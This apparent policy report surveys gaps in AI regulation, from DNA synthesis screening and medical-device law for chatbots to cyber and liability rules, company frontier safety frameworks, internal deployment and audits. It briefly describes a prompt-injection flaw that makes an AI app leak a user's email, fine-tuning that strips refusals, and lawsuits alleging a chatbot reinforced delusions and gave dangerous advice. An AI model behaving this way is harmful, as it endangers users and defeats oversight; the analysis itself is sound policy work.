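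Watermarks could link biological AI models to DNA synthesis screening. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a prototype from Google DeepMind that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A supplier that found the mark would know that a model had produced the design, but not whether the design was dangerous. The absence of a mark would prove little while most developers didn't use it. Chan and colleagues also caution that researchers have tested some similar methods for marking sequences only on computers.

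Frontier law may apply when a general-purpose model does the biological work. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, has designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, which scientists confirmed in experiments. A general model can also use a specialized one as a tool. A large developer's framework would then cover the general model, but the developer would decide whether to test the two together, and the maker of the specialized model would still have no duty under that law.

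### Whether screening is enough

If screening worked perfectly, biological models might not need rules of their own. A sequence can't infect anyone while it exists only as data, and many AI designs would fail in a laboratory anyway. Screening can stop a design whether it comes from an open model, a foreign model or one known only to a criminal group, whereas rules for developers can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Screening also leaves scientists free to study and share models. Mehta and Hopkins report that researchers still regard synthesis as the key point for intercepting misuse.

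This is a strong argument for making screening universal, but a weaker one for relying on it alone. Some of its leading supporters now doubt that it would be enough. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that campaigns for DNA screening, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Meeting the first goal could still leave almost a fifth of suppliers without full screening. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), posted the day after the White House issued NSTM-6, says that advances in assembling DNA have made gene-length screening "insufficient as a standalone safeguard". It adds that AI agents may have made many current screening methods inadequate without further updates.

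They remain optimistic that better software and screening of shorter sequences can solve much of this. But they are prepared to give screening a lower priority if it becomes less reliable, and Sentinel Bio is starting a program on other physical controls, covering contract laboratories, automated laboratories and live pathogens. They know of nobody working full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers, though their goals depend on it.

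S. 3741 describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader biosecurity strategy. Gronvall considers screening necessary but would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic of any origin. Chan and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, with duties for model developers, suppliers and laboratories that increase with the danger of a model's capabilities. The developer of an open model has to apply its safeguards before publication, but the frontier laws require nothing from the developer of a model like Evo 2 at that stage.

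## Cybersecurity, product and sector rules applied to general-purpose models

Unlike biological models, which fall outside the frontier laws partly because they are too specialized, chatbots fall outside much of product law because they are too general. Regulators of medical devices, toys and hiring software start from a product's intended purpose, and a chatbot's maker can truthfully say that it has no specific one.

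### Why purpose matters

A regulator can tell what to test from a product's purpose. A thermometer has to measure temperature, so an inspector can compare its readings with those of a better instrument. Wang and colleagues explain that developers can evaluate a task-specific AI system in much the same way, because the task supplies a target and limits the inputs the system will receive. A model trained to predict text has no such target, so testers fall back on general abilities such as reasoning, and scores for these often don't predict well how the model will perform on a real job.

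EU device law also requires manufacturers to start from purpose when they assess safety. They must define a device's intended use, then estimate, reduce and monitor the risks of that use, according to Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt's *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*. This is hard for a general-purpose model because nobody can list every question a patient might ask.

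Regulating products by their intended purpose also limits what each regulator covers. Surgeons use email and spreadsheets, but few people want a medical regulator to approve either. A general product is therefore usually subject only to consumer and liability law, even if some buyers use it in hospitals. This caused little trouble when general products could do little specialist work, such as judging whether a lump is cancer, without an expert.

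### A chatbot that gives medical advice

Suppose a company offers a general chatbot on a website and in a phone app, with terms stating that it is not for diagnosis. A man with chest pain asks whether he needs an ambulance. The chatbot replies that he probably has heartburn, and he dies that night.

In the United States, the disclaimer doesn't settle whether the chatbot is a medical device. eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) directs officials to the maker's "objective intent", which they can infer from the product's design or from the maker's knowledge that people use the product for something it neither labels nor advertises. The federal regulation protects a firm that merely knows health care providers are using an authorized device in a new way, but that protection doesn't apply here because the chatbot is not an authorized device and the man was not a health care provider.

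The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), by two Harvard students, applies this reasoning to ChatGPT Health. OpenAI launched the product on January 7, 2026, to let users connect their medical records, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*. OpenAI says it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The students argue that leaving out safeguards that would stop people from seeking a diagnosis is part of the product's design and therefore evidence of intent. This argument is rather broad, since it would also make a search engine without such safeguards a medical device.

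The Food and Drug Administration's guidance gives the students better support. Congress has exempted some software that advises health care professionals. But under FDA's nonbinding *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The agency can still decline to enforce its rules against software it considers low-risk.

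The FDA's leadership has shown little interest in regulating chatbots. In January 2026 Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said of products "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google" that "we're not going to outrun that lion", according to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. Makary thought the agency should promote these products and guard against major safety concerns.

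An FDA discussion paper from August leaves open when a generative AI function counts as a device, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency lists "unclear intended-use boundaries" among the risks of these products, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes. The FDA's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes it as neither guidance nor a change of policy. The FDA can therefore make a fair case that it has authority over the chatbot, but nothing obliges it to use that authority.

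European device law gives more weight to the maker's own words. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines intended purpose by the label, the instructions, the sales material and the maker's clinical evaluation. That definition doesn't mention what the maker knows about actual use, and one of the regulation's recitals excludes general-purpose software even when people use it in health care. Clifford Chance's *Is ChatGPT a medical device?* (2023) reports a lawyer's view that ChatGPT's functions look diagnostic, but that its classification depends first on what the manufacturer intends. Britain's regulator, the MHRA, similarly wrote in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that a general model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claim for it.

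The EU's top court had already applied this approach to hardware in *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), ruling that equipment for recording brain activity is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The approach encourages manufacturers to label medically useful products as non-medical, a problem that *AI Robotics in Healthcare Between the EU Medical Device Regulation* singles out. People in health care increasingly use general models for work such as summarizing patients' records, according to Law for Health and Life's *Regulatory gaps in AI-powered medical chatbots* (2025), while makers of dedicated medical chatbots have to get their products certified.

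Under the EU's AI Act, the chatbot could be high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, such as a medical device, or if its use is on the Act's own list. The list includes sorting emergency patients by urgency, but not medical advice in general.

The man's question about an ambulance comes close to emergency sorting, but here too the legal test is the use the provider intends. Freshfields reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough, and the provider should describe the intended use across its instructions, advertising and technical documents. An advertisement that showed the chatbot telling people whether to call an ambulance would therefore be evidence that the company intended that use. Even if the chatbot counted as high-risk, the rules for listed uses don't apply until December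 2027.

In practice, no device regulator checks the chatbot's medical answers. The American frontier laws don't cover them either, because one patient's death is far below their threshold for catastrophic risk.

### The same model sold for diagnosis

If a second company licenses the model and sells it to the public as a tool for diagnosing heart disease, the legal position is very different, even though the weights are identical.

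| Law | General chatbot | Same model sold to patients for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | Arguably a device, but the FDA has not treated chatbots as devices | A device, which usually needs FDA review before sale |
| EU device law | Probably not a device | A device, which needs certification by an independent body |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Probably not high-risk | High-risk, with duties from August 2, 2028 |
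| Who answers for the medical use | Usually nobody in particular | The company selling the tool |

In the United States, a company that sells a model for a new purpose takes on new duties even if another company built the model. The FDA has cleared at least one such product. McGuireWoods reports that UpDoc, a clinical AI company, announced in June 2026 what it calls the first cleared medical device with a language model that talks to patients. The clearance covers only prescription-only software for managing type 2 diabetes, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*.

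If the company sold its tool only to doctors, it might avoid FDA review. At FDA's public briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official explained that a language model function may qualify for the exemption if it lets professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that supports urgent decisions does not qualify, because a doctor would have too little time to check it. Software that analyzes medical images does not qualify either. Under the guidance, these include pictures taken for non-medical reasons, so a tool that examined a mole in a holiday photograph would count as a device.

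In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs certification by an independent body. The rules are strictest where a wrong decision could kill, as with heart disease. AI software that needs this certification is also high-risk under the AI Act. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the political agreement of May 2026 kept medical devices in that category. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The test does not depend on compute, so the company could take on a provider's duties without retraining the model.

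A manufacturer that builds a medical device on a general-purpose model may struggle to meet the FDA's requirements, because it didn't build the model and may not know how the developer trained or tested it. According to Covington, the FDA expects the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device rather than the underlying model alone. The agency has asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to the developer's updates to that model. It has also suggested that developers file information with the FDA for device makers to cite, but filing would be voluntary.

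A company that is open about its medical purpose therefore faces months of review, while a competitor with vague advertising may face none, even if more patients rely on its product. Regulating every general chatbot as a device would remove that advantage, but it would require a test of medical safety for a product with unlimited uses. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency is considering one way to build such a test, a "competency-based approach" inspired by how human clinicians earn their credentials. Doctors also face questions that nobody can list in advance, and examiners license them by testing a sample of those questions. But the approach would apply only to products that the FDA already treats as devices.

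### Cybersecurity law

Intended purpose matters less in cybersecurity law, where coverage depends mostly on whether a company sells digital products or runs an important service. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act applies to digital products, and NIS2, a 2022 directive, applies to organizations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, along with any of the maker's remote computing that the product needs to do its job. It therefore covers a developer's phone app together with the hosted model behind it. The same model offered only through a website would probably fall outside the Act, because a recital excludes websites that don't support such a product. If another company builds its own app on the developer's model, the Act covers the app but not the model, because the model is a cloud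 service outside that company's responsibility.

It is unclear whether an open model's weights count as software, because the Act defines software as computer code and a file of numbers fits that definition badly. Even if weights do count, a publisher that makes no money from a free and open-source release does not have a manufacturer's duties. Earning money from related services could change that, and a license that restricts how people use the model might not qualify as open-source. A company that builds an open model into a product it sells is that product's manufacturer and must check its third-party components.

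Under the reporting duty already in force, manufacturers must report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. A flaw that lets a malicious web page trick an AI app into sending out a user's email could qualify. From December 2027, products must also be secure by design, which mostly means protecting the product and its user's data. One requirement also protects third parties, since products must minimize their negative effects on the availability of other networks' services. That might eventually matter for AI agents, but it wouldn't cover an agent that quietly copied someone else's files.

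NIS2 generally applies to organizations in listed sectors that have at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in annual turnover and balance sheet. AI development is not a listed sector, but the directive's recitals count software offered over the internet as cloud computing, which is. A company that sells access to a hosted model is therefore probably covered, and a foreign one must appoint a representative in the EU. A developer without such a service might still be covered as a commercial research organization, though publishing weights is not by itself a listed activity. A hospital or electricity company that deploys a model is itself covered and must manage the risks from its suppliers.

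These companies must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. For cloud providers, a 2024 Commission regulation counts an incident as significant if it could lead to the theft of the company's trade secrets. Regulators have not settled whether companies that offer hosted models legally count as cloud providers. If they do, a company whose model weights were stolen would have to tell a national authority within 24 hours, whereas California's SB 53 requires a report of such a theft only if someone is hurt.

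The closest American law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It will require covered organizations to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These requirements start only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule and moved its target to May 2026. Its 2024 proposal would cover organizations in 16 critical sectors, including information technology, if they exceed the federal size limits for a small business or meet other criteria. It would probably cover a leading AI developer.

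| Law | AI developer | Hosted model | Free open-weight model | Firm that deploys a model | In effect by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, for apps and devices it sells | Yes, behind the developer's own app | Mostly exempt unless the publisher earns money from it | Only if it sells a digital product | Reporting duties only |
| NIS2 | If large enough and in a listed sector | Probably, as a cloud service | No | If large enough and in a listed sector | Since October 2024, through national laws, many of them late |
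| US incident reporting act | Probably, if large | As one of the developer's systems | No | If in a critical sector and large enough | Starts only with CISA's final rule |

These laws can help against attackers who use AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that the AI-run campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. NIS2 already requires hospitals and power companies to address these weaknesses.

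But all three laws mainly protect the system under attack. If a criminal uses a hosted model to break into a hospital, the hospital may have to report the incident and explain its defenses. The model's developer usually has no such duty, because nobody broke into its systems or exploited a flaw in its product. Only the frontier laws or its own policies would require the developer to consider the danger.

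### Europe's new product liability rules

Liability under the EU's new Product Liability Directive depends on whether a product caused harm, so the directive can cover products that no regulator examined. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, and lawyers long disputed whether it covered software.

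Under the new directive, software is a product whether a customer downloads it or uses it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system is a manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable uses. A disclaimer therefore protects a chatbot company much less than it does under medical device law, because any such company can foresee medical questions.

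Proving a defect in a model with hundreds of billions of weights would be difficult, so the directive helps claimants. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

The family of the man with chest pain might still lose, because the directive's recitals state that information is not a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), a newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The EU's top court held that this didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that its answer was also information. The family would reply that the defect lay in software that generates unsafe answers. Courts have not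 yet decided between these arguments.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. The supply is commercial if the developer takes payment or requires personal data for purposes beyond the software's security or compatibility. If a company builds a free model into a product it sells, a person harmed by a defect in the model can claim against that company, but not against the noncommercial developer.

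Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it also becomes a manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard. This is close to a test based on effects, which the Commission's one-third rule for modified models lacks. A start-up that removed a model's safeguards with 10²² operations and sold the result could be liable as its manufacturer, but someone who posted the same version online free as a noncommercial open-source release would not.

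### How far existing law reaches

Some people conclude from laws like these that AI needs few rules of its own, because existing law already forbids discrimination, deception and dangerous products, and the specialist regulators know their fields. Wang and colleagues agree that sector rules already govern uses such as hiring, lending and housing, but argue that general-purpose models require new regulatory tools, both to enforce existing laws and to deal with new risks.

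In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same year, a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue the software company Workday as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its messages. The parties later agreed to settle.

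The largest test is now in state courts. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. OpenAI replied that it has built industry-leading protections for young users and will keep adding safeguards. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and private plaintiffs have filed dozens of cases.

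The suits rest on state consumer protection law (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). The states therefore don't have to show that ChatGPT is a medical device, or that OpenAI trained it with any particular amount of compute. They can argue that the company told the public its product was safe when it was not. No court has ruled on the allegations, but such cases can be expensive to defend. The suits follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). For harm of this kind, the threat of a lawsuit may partly substitute for oversight that the FDA has declined to provide.

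Lawsuits work best when the victims know what hurt them and the company has a record of the conversation. Many of the dangers that led to the frontier laws don't meet these conditions. A criminal who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves the developer no record, and investigators may never learn which model they used. If the publisher gave the weights away and advertised nothing to consumers, a consumer protection case would have little basis.

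The EU directive on compensation also doesn't cover some losses. It covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for business. If a hacker used a model to wreck a chemical plant's machinery, the owner would have no claim under the directive, but might have one under national negligence or contract law.

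A company's ability to pay also limits the damages victims can collect. A start-up with $50 million in assets can't compensate the victims of a $2 billion disaster, so the prospect of a larger judgment gives it little extra reason to be careful. Insurance would help only if the start-up bought enough, and none of these laws requires it to. A court generally can't award damages for a danger that hasn't hurt anyone yet, so developers mostly decide for themselves what precautions to take against a rare catastrophe.

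## What company safety frameworks leave out

The leading developers describe many of those precautions in their frontier safety frameworks. When the frameworks were purely voluntary, vague wording mattered mainly to a company's reputation. California can now sue a large developer for breaking its framework, so the wording may determine whether the state has a case.

### How a framework works

A framework sets a threshold for each dangerous ability it covers, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The company promises certain protections if tests show that a model has reached a threshold.

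OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches "High" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can reject their advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

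In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced Astra, the first model at the Critical level, which it reached for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already begun rewriting its safety framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

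Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to Mengesha, an alert at one of these levels leads to stricter safety requirements, much as it does at the other two companies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. The first is helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second is replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth is automating research, especially research on AI.

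For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. These can differ greatly. For example, Anthropic recommends that once AI automates AI research, developers be able to protect their models even from the most capable governments, but its own plan at that point is to complete ambitious research projects on achieving such security.

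Company safety frameworks leave a lot to judgment. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's standard for High models as too vague to show what level of assurance would be enough. Anthropic used to publish specific lists of controls for future models but now considers them too rigid. It prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe, but concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as strong.

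In late 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it organizes its decisions. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52 percent. Most of the frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no capability threshold for pausing development. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score is out of date. The scores also measure how closely a document matches good practice in other industries, not how likely the company is to cause a disaster.

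### What the law requires a framework to contain

SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address, including the developer's thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, response to safety incidents and the risks of using models internally. Each developer chooses what its framework says about these topics, so it could cover all ten and still set its threshold for biological weapons so high that no model would reach it for years. New York's RAISE Act also lists required topics and leaves the content to the developer.

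The EU's code of practice is more specific about which dangers to consider. Companies that sign it must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But each company still defines its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

The law may also enforce a different document from the one the company is known for. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, a much higher bar than SB 53's 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic therefore deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document. OpenAI did something similar in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which depends on legal compute thresholds that the Preparedness Framework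 doesn't use. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, which includes practices that go beyond the law.

Because of this separation, California's penalty for violating a framework probably wouldn't apply if a company broke a promise that appeared only in its voluntary policy. The state might still have a case under SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but it would have to show that the company had misled people, which is harder than showing that it broke a commitment.

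### Dangers that cross categories

Frameworks sort dangers by type. In the three companies' frameworks, Mengesha found no explicit triggers for harms that spread from one type to another. In one scenario, a cyberattack disrupts research laboratories and compromises their biosafety procedures. In others, large numbers of AI agents help commit crimes, or long-term use of a model causes serious psychological harm to vulnerable people.

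Mengesha's review describes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, but the current version has the same weakness. None of its four thresholds specifically covers cyberattacks, so a hacker's attack on a laboratory would not clearly fall under any of them. Anthropic's separate usage policy covers some other harms.

OpenAI has a cybersecurity threshold, and safeguards that stopped the attack would also protect the laboratory. A missing cross-category trigger therefore matters most when a model is moderately good at several things. Suppose a model can break into poorly defended networks and explain how a laboratory's containment depends on its computers, but reaches no threshold in cybersecurity or biology. Testing each ability separately would not trigger safeguards, though a criminal could use the two together.

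Adding a trigger for every combination of dangers would soon become unmanageable, since ten types make 45 pairs. Testers could instead give models a few realistic scenarios that require several abilities at once. Leaving out combinations is more serious after an attack than before it, because a company with no plan for a mixed emergency may not know whether to call a cybersecurity agency or a public health agency first.

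### When a rival has weaker safeguards

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original 2023 policy, the company would pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite turned the strictest standards into recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

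Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safety matches theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic considered likely and the one where the pressure to neglect safety would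 be greatest.

If Anthropic judges that the industry is creating high risk, it can justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to it. It must then publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must both approve.

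OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the level of danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Mengesha welcomes the openness of such conditional rules but objects that they relax a company's commitments when a rival behaves badly, without improving protection against the danger the rival has created. If one developer releases a model with weak safeguards and a second relaxes its own in response, a third can then cite both as an excuse to do the same.

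The argument that one more model adds little risk is much stronger for misuse than for accidents. A criminal who can already use an unguarded model gains little from a second one of equal ability. But one company's loss of control over its model does not make another company's model safer. If each of ten developers has an independent 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of control, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. A developer that eliminated its own risk would lower that figure by about 0.9 percentage points, almost as much as the 1 point it would remove if it were the only developer.

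SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework, but the company must publish any material change within 30 days, along with a justification. Customers, employees and legislators can then object, but the Attorney General can enforce only the new version.

A developer can be more cautious than its policy requires. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

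### Models used only inside the company

A developer that pauses public releases can still use its newest models internally. Kwon and Casper explain that this internal deployment can be more dangerous than a release because employees often use versions that comply with any request, and may let a model read private code, change software or start training other models. Customers, journalists and competitors can't see any of this. Kwon and Casper looked for three gaps in the laws as they stood in January 2026.

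| Problem | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear scope | Cover models that a company uses "extensively" inside, without defining the word | Probably cover a model built into a system for the company's own use |
| Assessment at fixed points | Summaries of internal risk every quarter | New assessment after a material change, as judged by the company |
| Regulators' lack of information | Summaries only, with no independent check | Detailed reports only for models placed on the market |

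The first problem is that it is unclear when a company's duties begin. Both states require developers to review a model's risks before using it extensively inside the company. If 30 engineers try a new model for a month, one company might call that a trial and another extensive use. New York's 2026 amendments did not resolve this question.

The EU AI Act's rules for models refer to placing a model on the market, which seems to exclude one that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper argue that such a model can still be covered, because the Act's recitals treat a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, including for its own use. An internal coding agent in a developer's Paris office would probably qualify. The argument is weaker for a model that the developer uses only in San Francisco, because the Act concerns systems put into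 service in the EU. The 2026 delay to the EU's high-risk rules didn't resolve this.

Even where the law clearly applies, an assessment can quickly go out of date. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February through further training and connections to new tools. By March it may be able to do much more, though no single change was large enough to require a disclosure. SB 53's quarterly summary would eventually reflect the difference, but the law also lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule. The EU's code lists events that should prompt a new assessment, such as access to additional tools, which suits a constantly changing model better than a fixed schedule does. But the company still decides whether its earlier safety argument has been materially undermined.

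Third, regulators often don't know what to ask for. The EU's AI Office may receive a company's general framework and reports of serious incidents without learning what an unreleased model can do. A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights. But its ban on deploying a model without complying wouldn't cover a model used only inside the company, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside it.

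Later laws have addressed this third problem more than the other two. The AI Office can now enforce its demands for documents and model access. New York will learn from registration which companies to watch, but not which models they use internally. Kwon and Casper also noted that New York, unlike California, did not protect employees who report dangers. Connecticut has since adopted this protection, though it helps only if an employee notices the problem and is willing to report it.

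Anthropic's voluntary policy goes further than the state laws on internal models. It requires a public risk report every three to six months, covering any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those covered in earlier reports. The reports must also include any model that does large-scale research without human direction. If Anthropic concludes between reports that an internal model is riskier, it has 30 days from that conclusion to publish an analysis, so a slow assessment delays disclosure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results.

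### Comparing promises with practice

A reviewer can learn from a framework what a company has promised, but not whether it has kept those promises. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of its own policy in several ways. It had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, which could make a model look less capable than it was. Anthropic judged that these lapses created minimal risk.

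A dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much outside reviewers depend on access to internal evidence. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. In August 2026 the company reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models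 had not crossed it.

METR published that review on November 5, nearly four months after the date it assessed. Five days later Anthropic disclosed that it now considered the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The disclosure appeared in a filing for its planned sale of shares, and Zinner found no separate announcement. The public thus learned this through securities law, which exists to protect investors, and no AI law had required the company to announce it.

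It is unclear what the determination requires Anthropic to do. Its policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the research threshold. But Anthropic doesn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has crossed it. The company could therefore argue that it has met the threshold as an organization but that none of its current models requires the review.

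Outside reviewers have had varying access and freedom to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed their review but made no redactions. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, but it discloses that, to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Readers therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

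OpenAI has begun to let assessors work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, and sets rules for on-site work, conversations with employees and publication. These assessors can look for differences between the written safeguards and what engineers do day to day. They are there with OpenAI's consent, which the company could withdraw.

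Starting in 2028, Illinois will require annual audits whether or not a company consents. Auditors can report a company for skipping a test that its framework promises. But if the framework never mentions a danger, the company could pass the audit without testing for it.

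## Tests and measurements of how much the gaps matter

Outside researchers can test for dangers that a framework leaves out, but a failed safeguard is only one step toward harm. The number of successful attacks in a year is roughly the number of people who try, times the chance that safeguards fail, times the chance that they can carry out the rest of the plan. If 20 people try, safeguards fail 90 percent of the time and one person in a hundred can do the rest, the result is 20 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.18 attacks a year, or about one every five or six years.

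Researchers have measured safeguard failures fairly well. They know much less about people's ability to cause harm once safeguards fail, and hardly anything about how many would try.

### Safeguards after fine-tuning

A small firm that adapts a model for dentists may unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. Researchers reported this effect in 2023 and 2024, using models that are now old. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several of those studies for the finding that fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples can severely degrade a model's safety. Filters for toxic training data don't prevent this, because the examples contain nothing toxic.

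In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council checked how reliable the effect is. They used two small open models, one from Meta with about 1 billion weights and one from Mistral with about 7 billion, and fine-tuned each on two public collections of ordinary questions and answers that contained nothing about safety. They repeated every run five times with different random starting values. Then they gave the models 440 unsafe requests, on subjects from hate speech to unqualified medical advice, and had another model judge whether each reply complied.

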